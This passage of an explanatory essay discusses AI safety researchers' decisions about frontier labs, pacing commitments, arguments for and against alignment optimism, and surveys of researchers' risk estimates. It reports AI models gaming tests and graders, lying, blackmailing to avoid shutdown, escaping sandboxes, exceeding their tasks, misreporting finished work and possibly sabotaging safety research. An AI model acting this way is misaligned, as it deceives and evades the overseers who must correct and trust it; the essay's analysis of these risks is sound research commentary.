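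Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date. Microsoft's AI chief objected that different labs' scores are not directly comparable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz raises a more serious problem. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same score, although almost three years of rapid progress separate them. Most of that progress came from reinforcement learning and reasoning, which perplexity doesn't capture. Pachocki concedes this and proposes combining perplexity with other measurements. Without them, a company could respect the limit and still build something far more dangerous.

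### Reasons to stay, and the replies

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written for years about AI systems seeking power, was already pessimistic when he joined Anthropic to help shape the character of its models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he put the chance that technology built by companies like Anthropic destroys humanity's future in double digits. Earlier that year, in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, he had listed restraint in developing capabilities as one of three things a civilisation needs to get through safely, along with progress on safety and the ability to assess risk. Coxon and Carlsmith could probably agree on most facts about the danger, but they made opposite decisions about working at the same company.

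One common reason for staying is that someone less careful would take the job. Marks said that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) applies this argument to a whole company. He reasons that many organisations can build powerful AI, so it matters a great deal how each one builds it. A careful and successful company can publish its safety methods, attract the best people and push its rivals to copy it, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

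Amodei concedes that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks even the best practices are far from good enough, so the first race doesn't justify the second.

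A calculation with invented numbers shows what they disagree about. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30% if the careful company doesn't exist. If it does exist, it has a 40% chance of reaching superintelligence first, which would cut the risk to 15%. The overall risk is then 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 30% = 24%, which is a good reason to work there. Now suppose that competition from the company also leaves everyone less time for safety work, raising the two risks to 20% and 36%. The overall risk is then 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 36% = 29.6%, barely lower than if the company didn't exist. Nobody knows which set of numbers is closer to the truth. An individual researcher has the same problem on a smaller scale, since the good she does by being more careful than her replacement depends on whether her employer's existence helps.

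Access is a more practical reason to stay, because many safety questions concern how the newest models behave, and those models are inside the labs. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei compares studying alignment on the models of 2023 to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria, and says today's models offer endless insight into what can go wrong. Pachocki similarly points out that chain-of-thought monitoring came out of work on reasoning models, so people who do no capabilities research might never have found it.

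One reason to stay at a lab is access to its models. Benton and Engels responded to this argument by joining METR, an outside evaluator. Amodei has since promised evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's, and Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman committed OpenAI to letting in independent evaluators. If those promises hold, researchers will no longer have to work for a lab to see what its models do. Mowshowitz writes that the access has so far fallen short of an employee's because the companies also have trade secrets to protect. Evaluators also mostly check other people's models, so a researcher with a new idea for training a frontier model safely still needs a company willing to try it.

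Other researchers stay because they hope AI will do the alignment research. Pachocki doubts that people will soon find a satisfactory theory of generalisation without help from more powerful AI, and OpenAI's first priority is to build an automated researcher and use it to work on alignment. This reason appeals most to people who are pessimistic about human progress, because AI's help would be less necessary if humans were about to solve alignment by themselves.

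Engels replied that he doubted present systems are safe enough to design their successors. Pachocki's own remarks raise another difficulty. He says present training methods improve skills that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to measure. Pretraining research has a clear score, which is the one he wants companies to use as a limit, but alignment research has no measure as good because models can recognise tests. An automated researcher would therefore probably speed up capabilities more than safety. Pachocki's forecast for 2027 is consistent with this, which is partly why he also asks for a limit.

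The last reason is influence. People inside a company can argue with its leaders, write its policies and refuse to sign off on a launch. Leike's experience in 2024 counts against this, because even he could not get his team the computing power OpenAI had promised it. Since then, however, both companies have done several things that safety staff could plausibly have wanted.

### Whether insiders changed company policy

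| When in 2026 | What the company did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models | Hugging Face incident; Astra's possible hacking ability |
| 12 September | Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded outside evaluators | AI speeding up AI research; Hugging Face incident |
| 28 September | Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests |
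| 30 November | Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to Anthropic's next pretraining run | Better security and alignment |

Amodei wrote in September that he had become convinced over a few months that companies must improve their models more slowly. He said AI had started to drive its own development, and that this could outpace people's ability to control it. He was also alarmed that the OpenAI agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the grader scoring them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

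Embedded evaluators were the first step of his plan, and the only one Anthropic could take alone. The next steps were limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, then a global agreement that included authoritarian governments. He thought spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. The later steps need governments, and their first reactions were negative. Alberto reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

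In November Amodei still thought a full pause was neither feasible nor desirable. He believed that AI could be built safely, and said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes this or how he would find out that he was wrong. This gap matters to a pessimist who works at Anthropic, because the promise to stop is worth little unless someone has decided what evidence would make the company stop.

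The delay moved the start of pretraining from November to January, while smaller-scale research continued. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic is the only source for both dates, and that Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. The prospectus makes the delay more likely to be real, since a false statement there carries legal risk. The delay did not affect existing products, and Anthropic released two new models on 9 November.

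In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of waiting. The effect is small because the delay applies to one run at one company, while the company's other research and all its rivals' work continue. Kokotajlo founded the project, so the estimate comes from the leavers' side of the argument. It also covers only the direct effect. The total would be much larger if the delay helped persuade Congress to impose the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants for every frontier lab.

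Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research during its first 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this absurdly little. If self-improvement took six more generations of models to become truly dangerous, as he supposes, the waits would add up to 84 days.

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that safety staff can matter. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had dropped a release planned for October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it deceived people more and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. If every pessimist at OpenAI had resigned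 in the spring, there might have been fewer people to run the tests or insist that the company act on the results. But the gap was short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November.

It is harder to say what caused the other steps. The incidents are the most likely cause of the August pauses, because OpenAI itself cited Hugging Face. Nolan describes the pauses as partly a response to the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which staff published in late July, but she doesn't say how she knows. Fist and Khan give her account some support in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, where they report that both companies' official accounts endorsed the letter and that Altman said the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". But leaders may say such things because their staff want to hear them, or because they already agree.

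In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun recalls the letter as coming before the Hugging Face news, but OpenAI had disclosed the incident on 21 July, about a week before the letter appeared. The organisers had probably begun collecting signatures before the disclosure, so the letter probably wasn't just a reaction to the incident, though it is hard to separate the letter's reception from it.

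The evidence that public resignations influenced the labs' decisions is weaker. Pachocki published his September essay before Coxon left. Amodei published his four days after Coxon's thread and one day after Benton's post, but named neither man among his reasons, though he borrowed the letter's phrase and linked to the letter. After Amodei's essay appeared, Altman said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, so the discussion there had probably begun before Coxon resigned. Coxon's thread may have led Amodei to publish sooner, since it brought the subject to a huge audience, but no public evidence shows that it changed what he decided. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the November delay, which leaves staff concern, the coming share sale and his own judgement as possible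 causes, perhaps in combination.

"Staff pressure" is also a slightly misleading term, because some of the staff who signed the letter asking the US government for help with the race were partly running that race. Pachocki's name is second on the list of signatories that akrolsmir copied in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and Amodei signed as well.

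## Researchers who think safety work is on track or the danger overstated

Adrià Garriga-Alonso had worked at FAR.AI and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he left his safety job in December 2025 because he thought current strategies would be enough and saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work.

Several better-known researchers also became more optimistic that winter. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming that alignment research made no further progress. Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI in 2024 with a warning, wrote from Anthropic that he had never been so optimistic about alignment. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, said that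 basic methods for supervising AI had worked better than he expected, though people had put less effort into them than he hoped.

Only Leike worked at a frontier lab. All four had taken the danger seriously for years, and they grew more hopeful because of how the models turned out. Yann LeCun and other sceptics, by contrast, think the catastrophe was never plausible.

### Why some safety researchers became more hopeful

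Much of the hope comes from pretraining. In the 2010s many researchers expected advanced AI to come from reinforcement learning in simulated worlds. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go by playing millions of games against itself, and nobody knew how to teach such a system what people care about. Language models instead start from human writing, which is full of people praising, blaming and advising one another. Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that a model trained this way "understands human values fairly innately". When Anthropic trains a model to be harmless, it can rely on the model already having a good idea of what harm is.

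Dalrymple goes further, saying in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a published dialogue between Vals and davidad (Dalrymple's online name), that today's models are probably "in the right basin". A model in this basin will tend to improve towards good values, even if it is some way from them now. Dalrymple thinks it would be almost impossibly hard to get a model there by reinforcement learning alone, because developers would have to put a vast amount of information about human values into the reward. Human literature already contains that information, so a pretrained model starts in the basin. This is why his estimate fell so far without any new alignment technique, and why he expects even recursive self-improvement to go well more often than not.

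Dalrymple's figure covers only extinction. He told Vals that he regards it as an "anti-goal" for recognisably human systems to keep control of the distant future. Someone who counts permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe could agree with all his claims about the models and still give a much higher number. He himself called the remaining 5–8% unacceptable.

Some critics question how Dalrymple reached his view. In *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform*, Vendrov wrote that Dalrymple seemed to have changed his mind mostly by talking to models for thousands of hours. Vendrov argued that either the models had fooled an expert or alignment was basically solved. He later conceded that his summary did not fairly represent Dalrymple's view, and the truth could also lie between those two options. Long conversations are much stronger evidence of how a model talks than of what it will do on a three-day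 task with a score at the end.

Garriga-Alonso relied more on experiments. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* he discussed a test in which a simulated trading agent, under pressure from its managers, used an illegal tip and then covered it up. The agent almost never did this when its instructions strongly discouraged it, and did so nearly 100% of the time when they encouraged it. He concluded that the model had been trying to do what it thought its bosses wanted. In another experiment, a model trained against a lie detector that read its internal activity lied 5% of the time instead of 25%. He was surprised that the model didn't learn to fool the detector. He also noted that models' written reasoning was mostly honest and had never shown one planning to take over the world.

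Scott Alexander's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, in Astral Codex Ten, describes a well-behaved model that Owain Evans and colleagues trained to write insecure code. The model became nasty in general, suggesting theft as a way to make money and naming Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Some safety researchers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, thought this might be very good news. They reasoned that if one bad habit spreads to everything, the model must have a general idea of good and bad, so a few good habits might spread too.

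### Learning from mistakes

The other main reason for hope is that AI has improved gradually. Garriga-Alonso thinks developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, whereas in the older picture a system might go from harmless to unstoppable so quickly that its makers had only one chance to align it. He doesn't expect any single new model to gain a decisive advantage, because training is expensive, models improve fairly slowly during training, and progress has been smooth. Each aligned model can also help its makers supervise the next one.

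Leike's account of 2025 is the best example of this working. In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, he recalled that early models trained with heavy reinforcement learning had worried him enough that he wrote an internal memo. Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most of these models would blackmail people in tests to avoid being shut down.

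Anthropic measured model misbehaviour with automated audits, in which one AI agent receives a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to make the target model misbehave. A separate model then judges the conversation. Between May and November 2025, Anthropic's scores improved markedly over two rounds of releases, and OpenAI's and Google's models also improved. Fairly simple additions to the training data cut blackmail-like behaviour to essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

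Leike also gave a partial answer to the worry that models behave well only because they recognise a test. His team found that one dataset was making Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests, and removed it. The model then became both less aware of tests and less misaligned. If it had only been hiding its bad behaviour, it should have looked more misaligned. This is good evidence about one model, although AI systems did the auditing and judging, and Leike called the measure "very imperfect".

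Researchers can also deliberately make a model misbehave and test remedies on it. They call such models "model organisms", after the fruit flies that biologists study because they are easy to work with. The researchers know what flaw they put in, and this helps them check whether a remedy removed it or taught the model to hide it. Nobody can be sure of this with an ordinary model.

In summer 2026, Anthropic trained a copy of Claude on 80 of its real training environments that rewarded cheating, as ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026) reports. In simulations, the copy tried to escape its test environment, attack other companies' infrastructure and alter its own reward function. The model had not behaved nearly as badly before this training, which gives Anthropic a cause it can address.

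Astral Codex Ten adds that this model, nicknamed "Hacker Opus", still refused when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot. It complied only if it was told in the prompt that it would be graded and a grader was plainly visible in its environment. So its ethics had largely survived, as Garriga-Alonso and Dalrymple would predict. But a tester who asked it ordinary ethical questions would also have judged it safe.

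### The harder test

Leike, Hubinger and Greenblatt all qualify their good news by noting that current methods have worked on models that people can still check. Leike called this doing alignment "on easy mode". His team reads what the models write, notices problems and prepares training data to correct them. Once models do things that people can't follow, he wrote, the work would be like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust". Researchers could raise the score without knowing whether the models were better aligned.

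His team has already met a mild version of this problem on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, which have no clear right answer. It spent much of 2025 working on how to supervise such tasks, but made little progress and didn't know why.

Leike proposes to get around the problem by automating alignment research. He thinks the model doing it would only need to match human researchers, who could read its work because alignment is their own field. By January, Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code, and in an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

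A reader replied to the essay that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. Thousands of copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, and the research involves small judgements throughout, so nobody could pick out the doubtful parts to check.

Hubinger was also positive about existing models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he wrote that he would probably choose the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a median human if he had to pick one. He remained "very worried" about later models. When Garriga-Alonso argued that each model could help align the next, Hubinger answered that a misaligned model could be dangerous without taking over anything. It could quietly sabotage safety research, perhaps by flipping a sign in an experiment, and align its successor to itself.

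Dalrymple and Hubinger disagree about what happens to small errors. If each generation of models had a 98% chance (an invented figure) of passing on good values, and nobody corrected failures, the values would have about an 82% chance of surviving ten generations (0.98¹⁰). If Dalrymple is right about the basin, later models would tend to recover from errors, so the chance would be higher. If Hubinger is right, each generation would be harder to supervise than the last, so 98% would be too high for the later ones.

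Garriga-Alonso's reasons for leaving depended on other people staying. He told Hubinger that alignment was on track partly because Anthropic's staff were doing such a good job, and that things would be terrible if they all quit. He thought the existing effort was enough and that people outside the companies should turn to other problems, such as factory farming, the welfare of digital minds and the danger of one person seizing power.

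Greenblatt said that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability. He has put existential risk from misalignment at 7%, a figure similar to Dalrymple's but based on nearly opposite assumptions. Dalrymple assumed no further progress on alignment, while Greenblatt assumed international coordination and heavy investment in safety. Greenblatt also thought the risk depended greatly on how hard people tried.

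*An Explication of Alignment Optimism* gives a less flattering reason for trusting today's models, that they "couldn't seize power right now if they tried". Good behaviour from a system that could not succeed at behaving badly is weak evidence of how a system that could succeed would behave.

### What changed after the summer of 2026

Greenblatt's statements became more pessimistic during 2026, starting before the summer incidents. In April, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he described models that oversold their work, stopped early while claiming to have finished, and cheated on hard tasks without saying so. He was mostly using Anthropic's Opus 4.5, the model whose alignment scores had pleased Leike, and its successor Opus 4.6. He thought their ability to make their work look good was improving faster than their ability to do it well.

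The LessWrong forum post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes problems its writer saw while using models, often for long periods on very hard tasks, so most users would see fewer of them. He gave a 70% chance that the specific behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought something similar would very likely persist on tasks that are very hard to check. In the discussion of the post, a lab employee who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned" objected to its mood but disputed none of its particular claims.

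Greenblatt did most of the transcript analysis for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The more than one thousand transcripts were extremely long, too much for people to read, so the investigators used AI agents about as capable as the ones that had misbehaved. This was a fair test of whether AI can help people supervise AI, and it went badly. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' reports often missed key details or were wrong and overconfident. The investigators understood some main parts of what had happened only on the last day of their final visit. He concluded that the difficulty of overseeing AI agents was growing faster than the help that better AI provided.

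He also thought the conditions had been favourable, because the agents had reasoned in ordinary language and he had no strong reason to fear that his AI assistants would sabotage the investigation. METR now lists him among its technical staff.

Hubinger's views have changed less than the headlines suggest. His public agreement with Coxon in September is consistent with what he wrote in 2025, when he liked the models of the time but was afraid of the next ones.

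It is unclear whether Leike, Dalrymple or Garriga-Alonso have changed their minds, because their fullest statements all date from before the summer. Anthropic, Leike's employer, has since reported evidence that bears on his argument. It attributed the summer incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and noted that it had described both alignment problems in earlier reports on its models. The blackmail-like behaviour that Leike's team had removed was a different problem. Developers can learn from failures only if they notice them, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff did not find the January incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6, until August.

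Leike could fairly answer that the method worked, since Anthropic found the incident and its wider search turned up nothing else as serious. OpenAI staff made a similar point in July, after the company took an internal model offline to build new safeguards. The model, which had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry, had kept getting around its restrictions. A pseudonymous employee known as roon thought it boded "quite well for safety" that the company had withdrawn a system its staff loved. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praised the decision but replied that using each failure to find the underlying problem can work, while repeatedly patching the symptoms is "sitting on a time bomb".

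Anthropic ran its Hacker Opus experiment to try to find a cause, but some of its staff seem more relaxed. Zvi reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that he met people there who expected to "muddle through" because they ran things better than their rivals.

### The view that the danger is overstated

LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award for his work on neural networks, doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence. After years as Meta's chief AI scientist, he left to found a company that builds systems meant to learn how the physical world works, which he thinks language models cannot do well. When Leike resigned in 2024, LeCun replied that people needed the beginnings of a design for something smarter than a house cat before urgently working out how to control AI much smarter than humans. He compared the worry to demanding, in 1925, a way to control jet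 airliners, which engineers later made safe by refining real jets.

He also argues that intelligence is separate from the wish to dominate. In his view, people want power because they evolved as social animals that competed for status, and developers need not build that desire into a machine. In his preferred design, developers would give a system its objectives and guardrails directly, and it could act only in ways that satisfied them.

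Yann LeCun's claim that AI systems are not yet as smart as a house cat has held up poorly. A system that disproves a conjecture in geometry may still be worse than a cat at jumping onto a shelf, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need physical skills. His argument that intelligence doesn't imply a desire to dominate has held up better, since those agents seem to have been trying to get a high score.

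In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will change the world as much as electricity did, but expect it to take decades, because companies, laws and habits change slowly even when inventions come quickly. They think a system's intelligence matters less than how much power people give it. In their view, nobody sensible would give an AI control of something important before it had proved reliable on smaller things, and a system that pursued its goals in absurdly literal ways would fail long before it was given that control.

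In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can control AI without solving alignment. Organizations already limit the damage from unreliable software and untrustworthy employees through audits, restricted access and automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor want society to become resilient to many kinds of failure, and warn that restricting AI to a few companies would concentrate power.

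Ramez Naam, a technologist and former Microsoft engineer, shares that last concern. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), he proposes using many competing AIs to check one another. He said he would reconsider if he believed that a single model could pose a material extinction risk, so he evidently doesn't believe it now. Decker, in *AI Alignment is the Default*, objects to how early theorists framed the problem. In the 2000s they imagined AI as a hand-written program with its own goals, and largely failed to anticipate machine learning. He thinks nobody can align a technology that doesn't exist yet, and that people will test and patch real systems as they do other products. Sceptics sometimes add that alarm helps careers and sales.

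Pessimists reply that today's worry no longer rests on those early theories. Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made ChatGPT usable, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that training rewards current models for high scores, so they learn to pursue them, and that when developers punish cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks AI will speed up its own development within a year or two. If people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would put the chance of an AI takeover at about even.

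This is also an answer to Narayanan and Kapoor. The slow spread of technology through hospitals and banks does little to delay an AI company that uses AI for its own research. And in July, OpenAI's agents took power over Hugging Face that nobody had given them. Limited access and automatic cut-offs would have helped, as Narayanan and Kapoor would say, but OpenAI had meant the test environment to be closed. Narayanan and Kapoor's remedy depends on the companies being good at containment, which they had just failed to be.

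Christiano thinks the Hugging Face incident followed almost the same course that a takeover attempt would. He says it mainly lacked agents that saw humans as obstacles and had the ambition to take over completely. LeCun could reasonably say that this is a major difference. But Greenblatt's April essay describes how something like ambition could develop without any instinct to dominate. Developers sometimes judge a task long after the model has finished it, so a model that cares about looking successful might learn to tamper with whatever could later expose it. It would have to control more as its tasks became longer and larger.

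## What surveys of machine learning researchers show

The people who resigned from frontier labs, and most of those who argued with them, had spent years thinking about AI safety or working with people who did. Most machine learning researchers have done neither. They work at universities or ordinary companies on problems such as reading medical scans or translating text, and few of them know a frontier lab's secrets or own its shares. If they were also pessimistic, it would be harder to attribute the pessimism to the culture of a few companies.

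Surveys suggest that machine learning researchers are pessimistic in a limited sense. Most give an AI catastrophe a probability well above zero and want more safety research, but very few name extinction as their greatest worry. Hardly anyone has asked them whether safety work is keeping up with AI capabilities.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group led by Katja Grace, runs the best-known series of surveys. Her team asked nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The first two rounds went to researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 round, which added four more conferences and journals and drew 2,778 responses, up from 738 in 2022. A peer-reviewed version (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) compares the 2022 and 2023 results.

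For the 2023 round, the team collected about 21,800 names from papers published the year before and found 18,459 working email addresses. About 15% of those contacted replied, which is fairly ordinary for a survey of this size. The team offered each person $50 and kept the invitation vague so that it would not appeal mainly to people already worried about extinction. About 95% of those who began the survey finished it.

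Two parts of the survey covered extinction. In the first, nearly all respondents had to imagine that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later, each respondent got one of three more direct questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The three questions differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a time limit.

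| What respondents judged in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| "Future AI advances" causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

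In the last row, people asked about losing control of AI gave a median of 10%, while people asked about catastrophe from AI advances in general gave 5%. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one way that AI advances could end in catastrophe (a war fought with AI-designed weapons is another), and it can't be likelier than all the ways together. The same thing happened in 2022. In 2023 the gap between the two means was about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This is a framing effect, a change in people's answers caused by the wording of the question. Naming a mechanism probably made the disaster easier to picture.

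Framing affected the forecasts of dates much more. On average, respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to outperform humans at every *task* by 2047, but at every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

A 2023 experiment by Karger and others, which Grace and colleagues discuss, is more worrying. College graduates gave probabilities of an AI catastrophe that were lower by a factor of nearly a million when the question included examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". A drop of that size would turn 5% into one in 20 million. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 defence of the method, Grace replies that somebody who meant a tiny number would surely type 0 or 1 rather than 5, and that the many answers of 10% or more can hardly be clumsy ways of writing a millionth.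 The reply seems right about what people meant, but it is less reassuring about how firmly they held those estimates. Giving half of the AI researchers in a survey the odds format would be a good test.

Worried people may also have been more likely to reply. Grace's best evidence against this is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Those respondents probably didn't spend 15 minutes on a survey because of a subject they had barely considered. It is still unknown how the 85% who didn't reply would have answered. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked researchers who had published at the same two conferences a very similar question for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), and the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%.

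All these questions measure only the size of the risk, and they do so roughly, because "disempowerment" is vaguer than extinction. Newspapers mostly left out the word "disempowerment". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* noted that the headlines of January 2024 were variations on researchers giving AI a 5% chance of wiping out humanity. Grace accepts that this shorthand can mislead, since some respondents wrote in that they had other disasters in mind.

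The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 did not obviously make researchers more afraid. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. Their median estimate for an extremely good outcome, however, fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2023. In 2023 they also expected machines that outdo humans at every task to arrive 13 years sooner than they had predicted a year earlier.

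### Wanting more safety research

Opinion on safety research changed more. The share of respondents who said society should prioritise it "more" or "much more" than it does now rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Nearly all of the rise came before ChatGPT was released. The 2016 figure is based on only 167 people, though, compared with 1,329 for 2023.

The team defined safety research broadly, as any work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks rather than improving its capabilities, with examples ranging from making algorithms easier to interpret to policy research. Someone who wanted more work on biased hiring software could therefore answer "much more" without thinking about extinction. Wanting more safety research also doesn't imply thinking that it's failing. People call for more cancer research partly because it is going well.

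For the questions on alignment, respondents read a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, including 21% who chose "much harder". But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Perhaps many of them thought the problem was real but too early to work on, which is close to LeCun's point that nobody in 1925 could have made jet airliners safe.

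The question about difficulty is only indirect evidence about the state of safety methods, because people can make quick progress on a hard problem. A more direct question asked whether users of typical advanced systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, and 61% thought this unlikely or very unlikely. Three years after the survey, Pachocki had a similar doubt about models' written reasoning.

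Grace and colleagues asked researchers what speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 38% chose faster, and 27% chose the current speed.

These answers are now three years old, and the respondents did not foresee how quickly AI would improve. They thought it would take 22 years for AI to have an even chance of proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals, but by the summer of 2026 an OpenAI model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Their views on risk may also have changed, in either direction. AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024 that might help show whether they have, but in October 2025 Grace was still describing its results as "coming soon", and they don't seem to have been published since.

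### Where the 3% figure comes from

In spring 2026 a much more comforting number began to circulate. A typical example is Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse*, whose headline goes well beyond the evidence, although the article gives the survey question correctly. The number comes from a University College London team's paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which asked AI researchers the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

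The question was open-ended, and the team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Existential risk came up in 3.4% of answers, but even the most frequent concern, malicious use, came up in only 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). The headline is right only if researchers who didn't mention a risk don't worry about it. By that reasoning, 89% of AI researchers don't worry about malicious use, which is implausible.

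The categories also split up worries that belong together. "Alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were counted separately from the 3%. Since some answers may have counted under more than one of these categories, the three together cover between 4.0% and 8.4%. Another category was "safety" (1.6%), for which the paper's example is "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety." This is very nearly the pessimism that made people leave the labs, but it isn't included in the 3%.

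The figure's meaning changed as it was reported. The team had asked researchers for their single top worry. Its abstract described the figure as the share who "prioritise existential risks", and headline writers then described it as the share who worry about them. The answers are also older than the headlines suggest, because the survey ran in June and July 2024, two years before the Hugging Face incident.

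The sample was large but harder to judge than Grace's. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to a preprint server, offered no compensation, and analysed 4,260 responses. They put the response rate at 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who began the survey. AI Impacts puts it at 4%, which counts only those who finished, gave their consent and were included in the analysis (4.3% of those invited). Grace's 15% also counts everybody who began, so the fair comparison is with the 7.6%.

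### The argument over framing

O'Donovan and colleagues think that Grace's surveys use the wrong kind of question. They argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. They add that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. They would rather ask scientists open questions about their own field and compare the answers with the public's. When they did this, 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them. Researchers and the British public also agreed on the three most common harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They conclude that policymakers and researchers should work on harms like these instead of speculating about future ones.

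Grace had answered some of this five months earlier, in response to a 2025 report of the same survey. She argued that guesses about the future are unavoidable, because a government that decides to speed up AI or regulate it is acting on one. She also thought it worth knowing whether people in the field are confident that AI poses no such danger, and the surveys show that they aren't. She did not claim that the numbers were accurate. AI Impacts lists the inconsistency of experts' predictions first among the survey's weaknesses.

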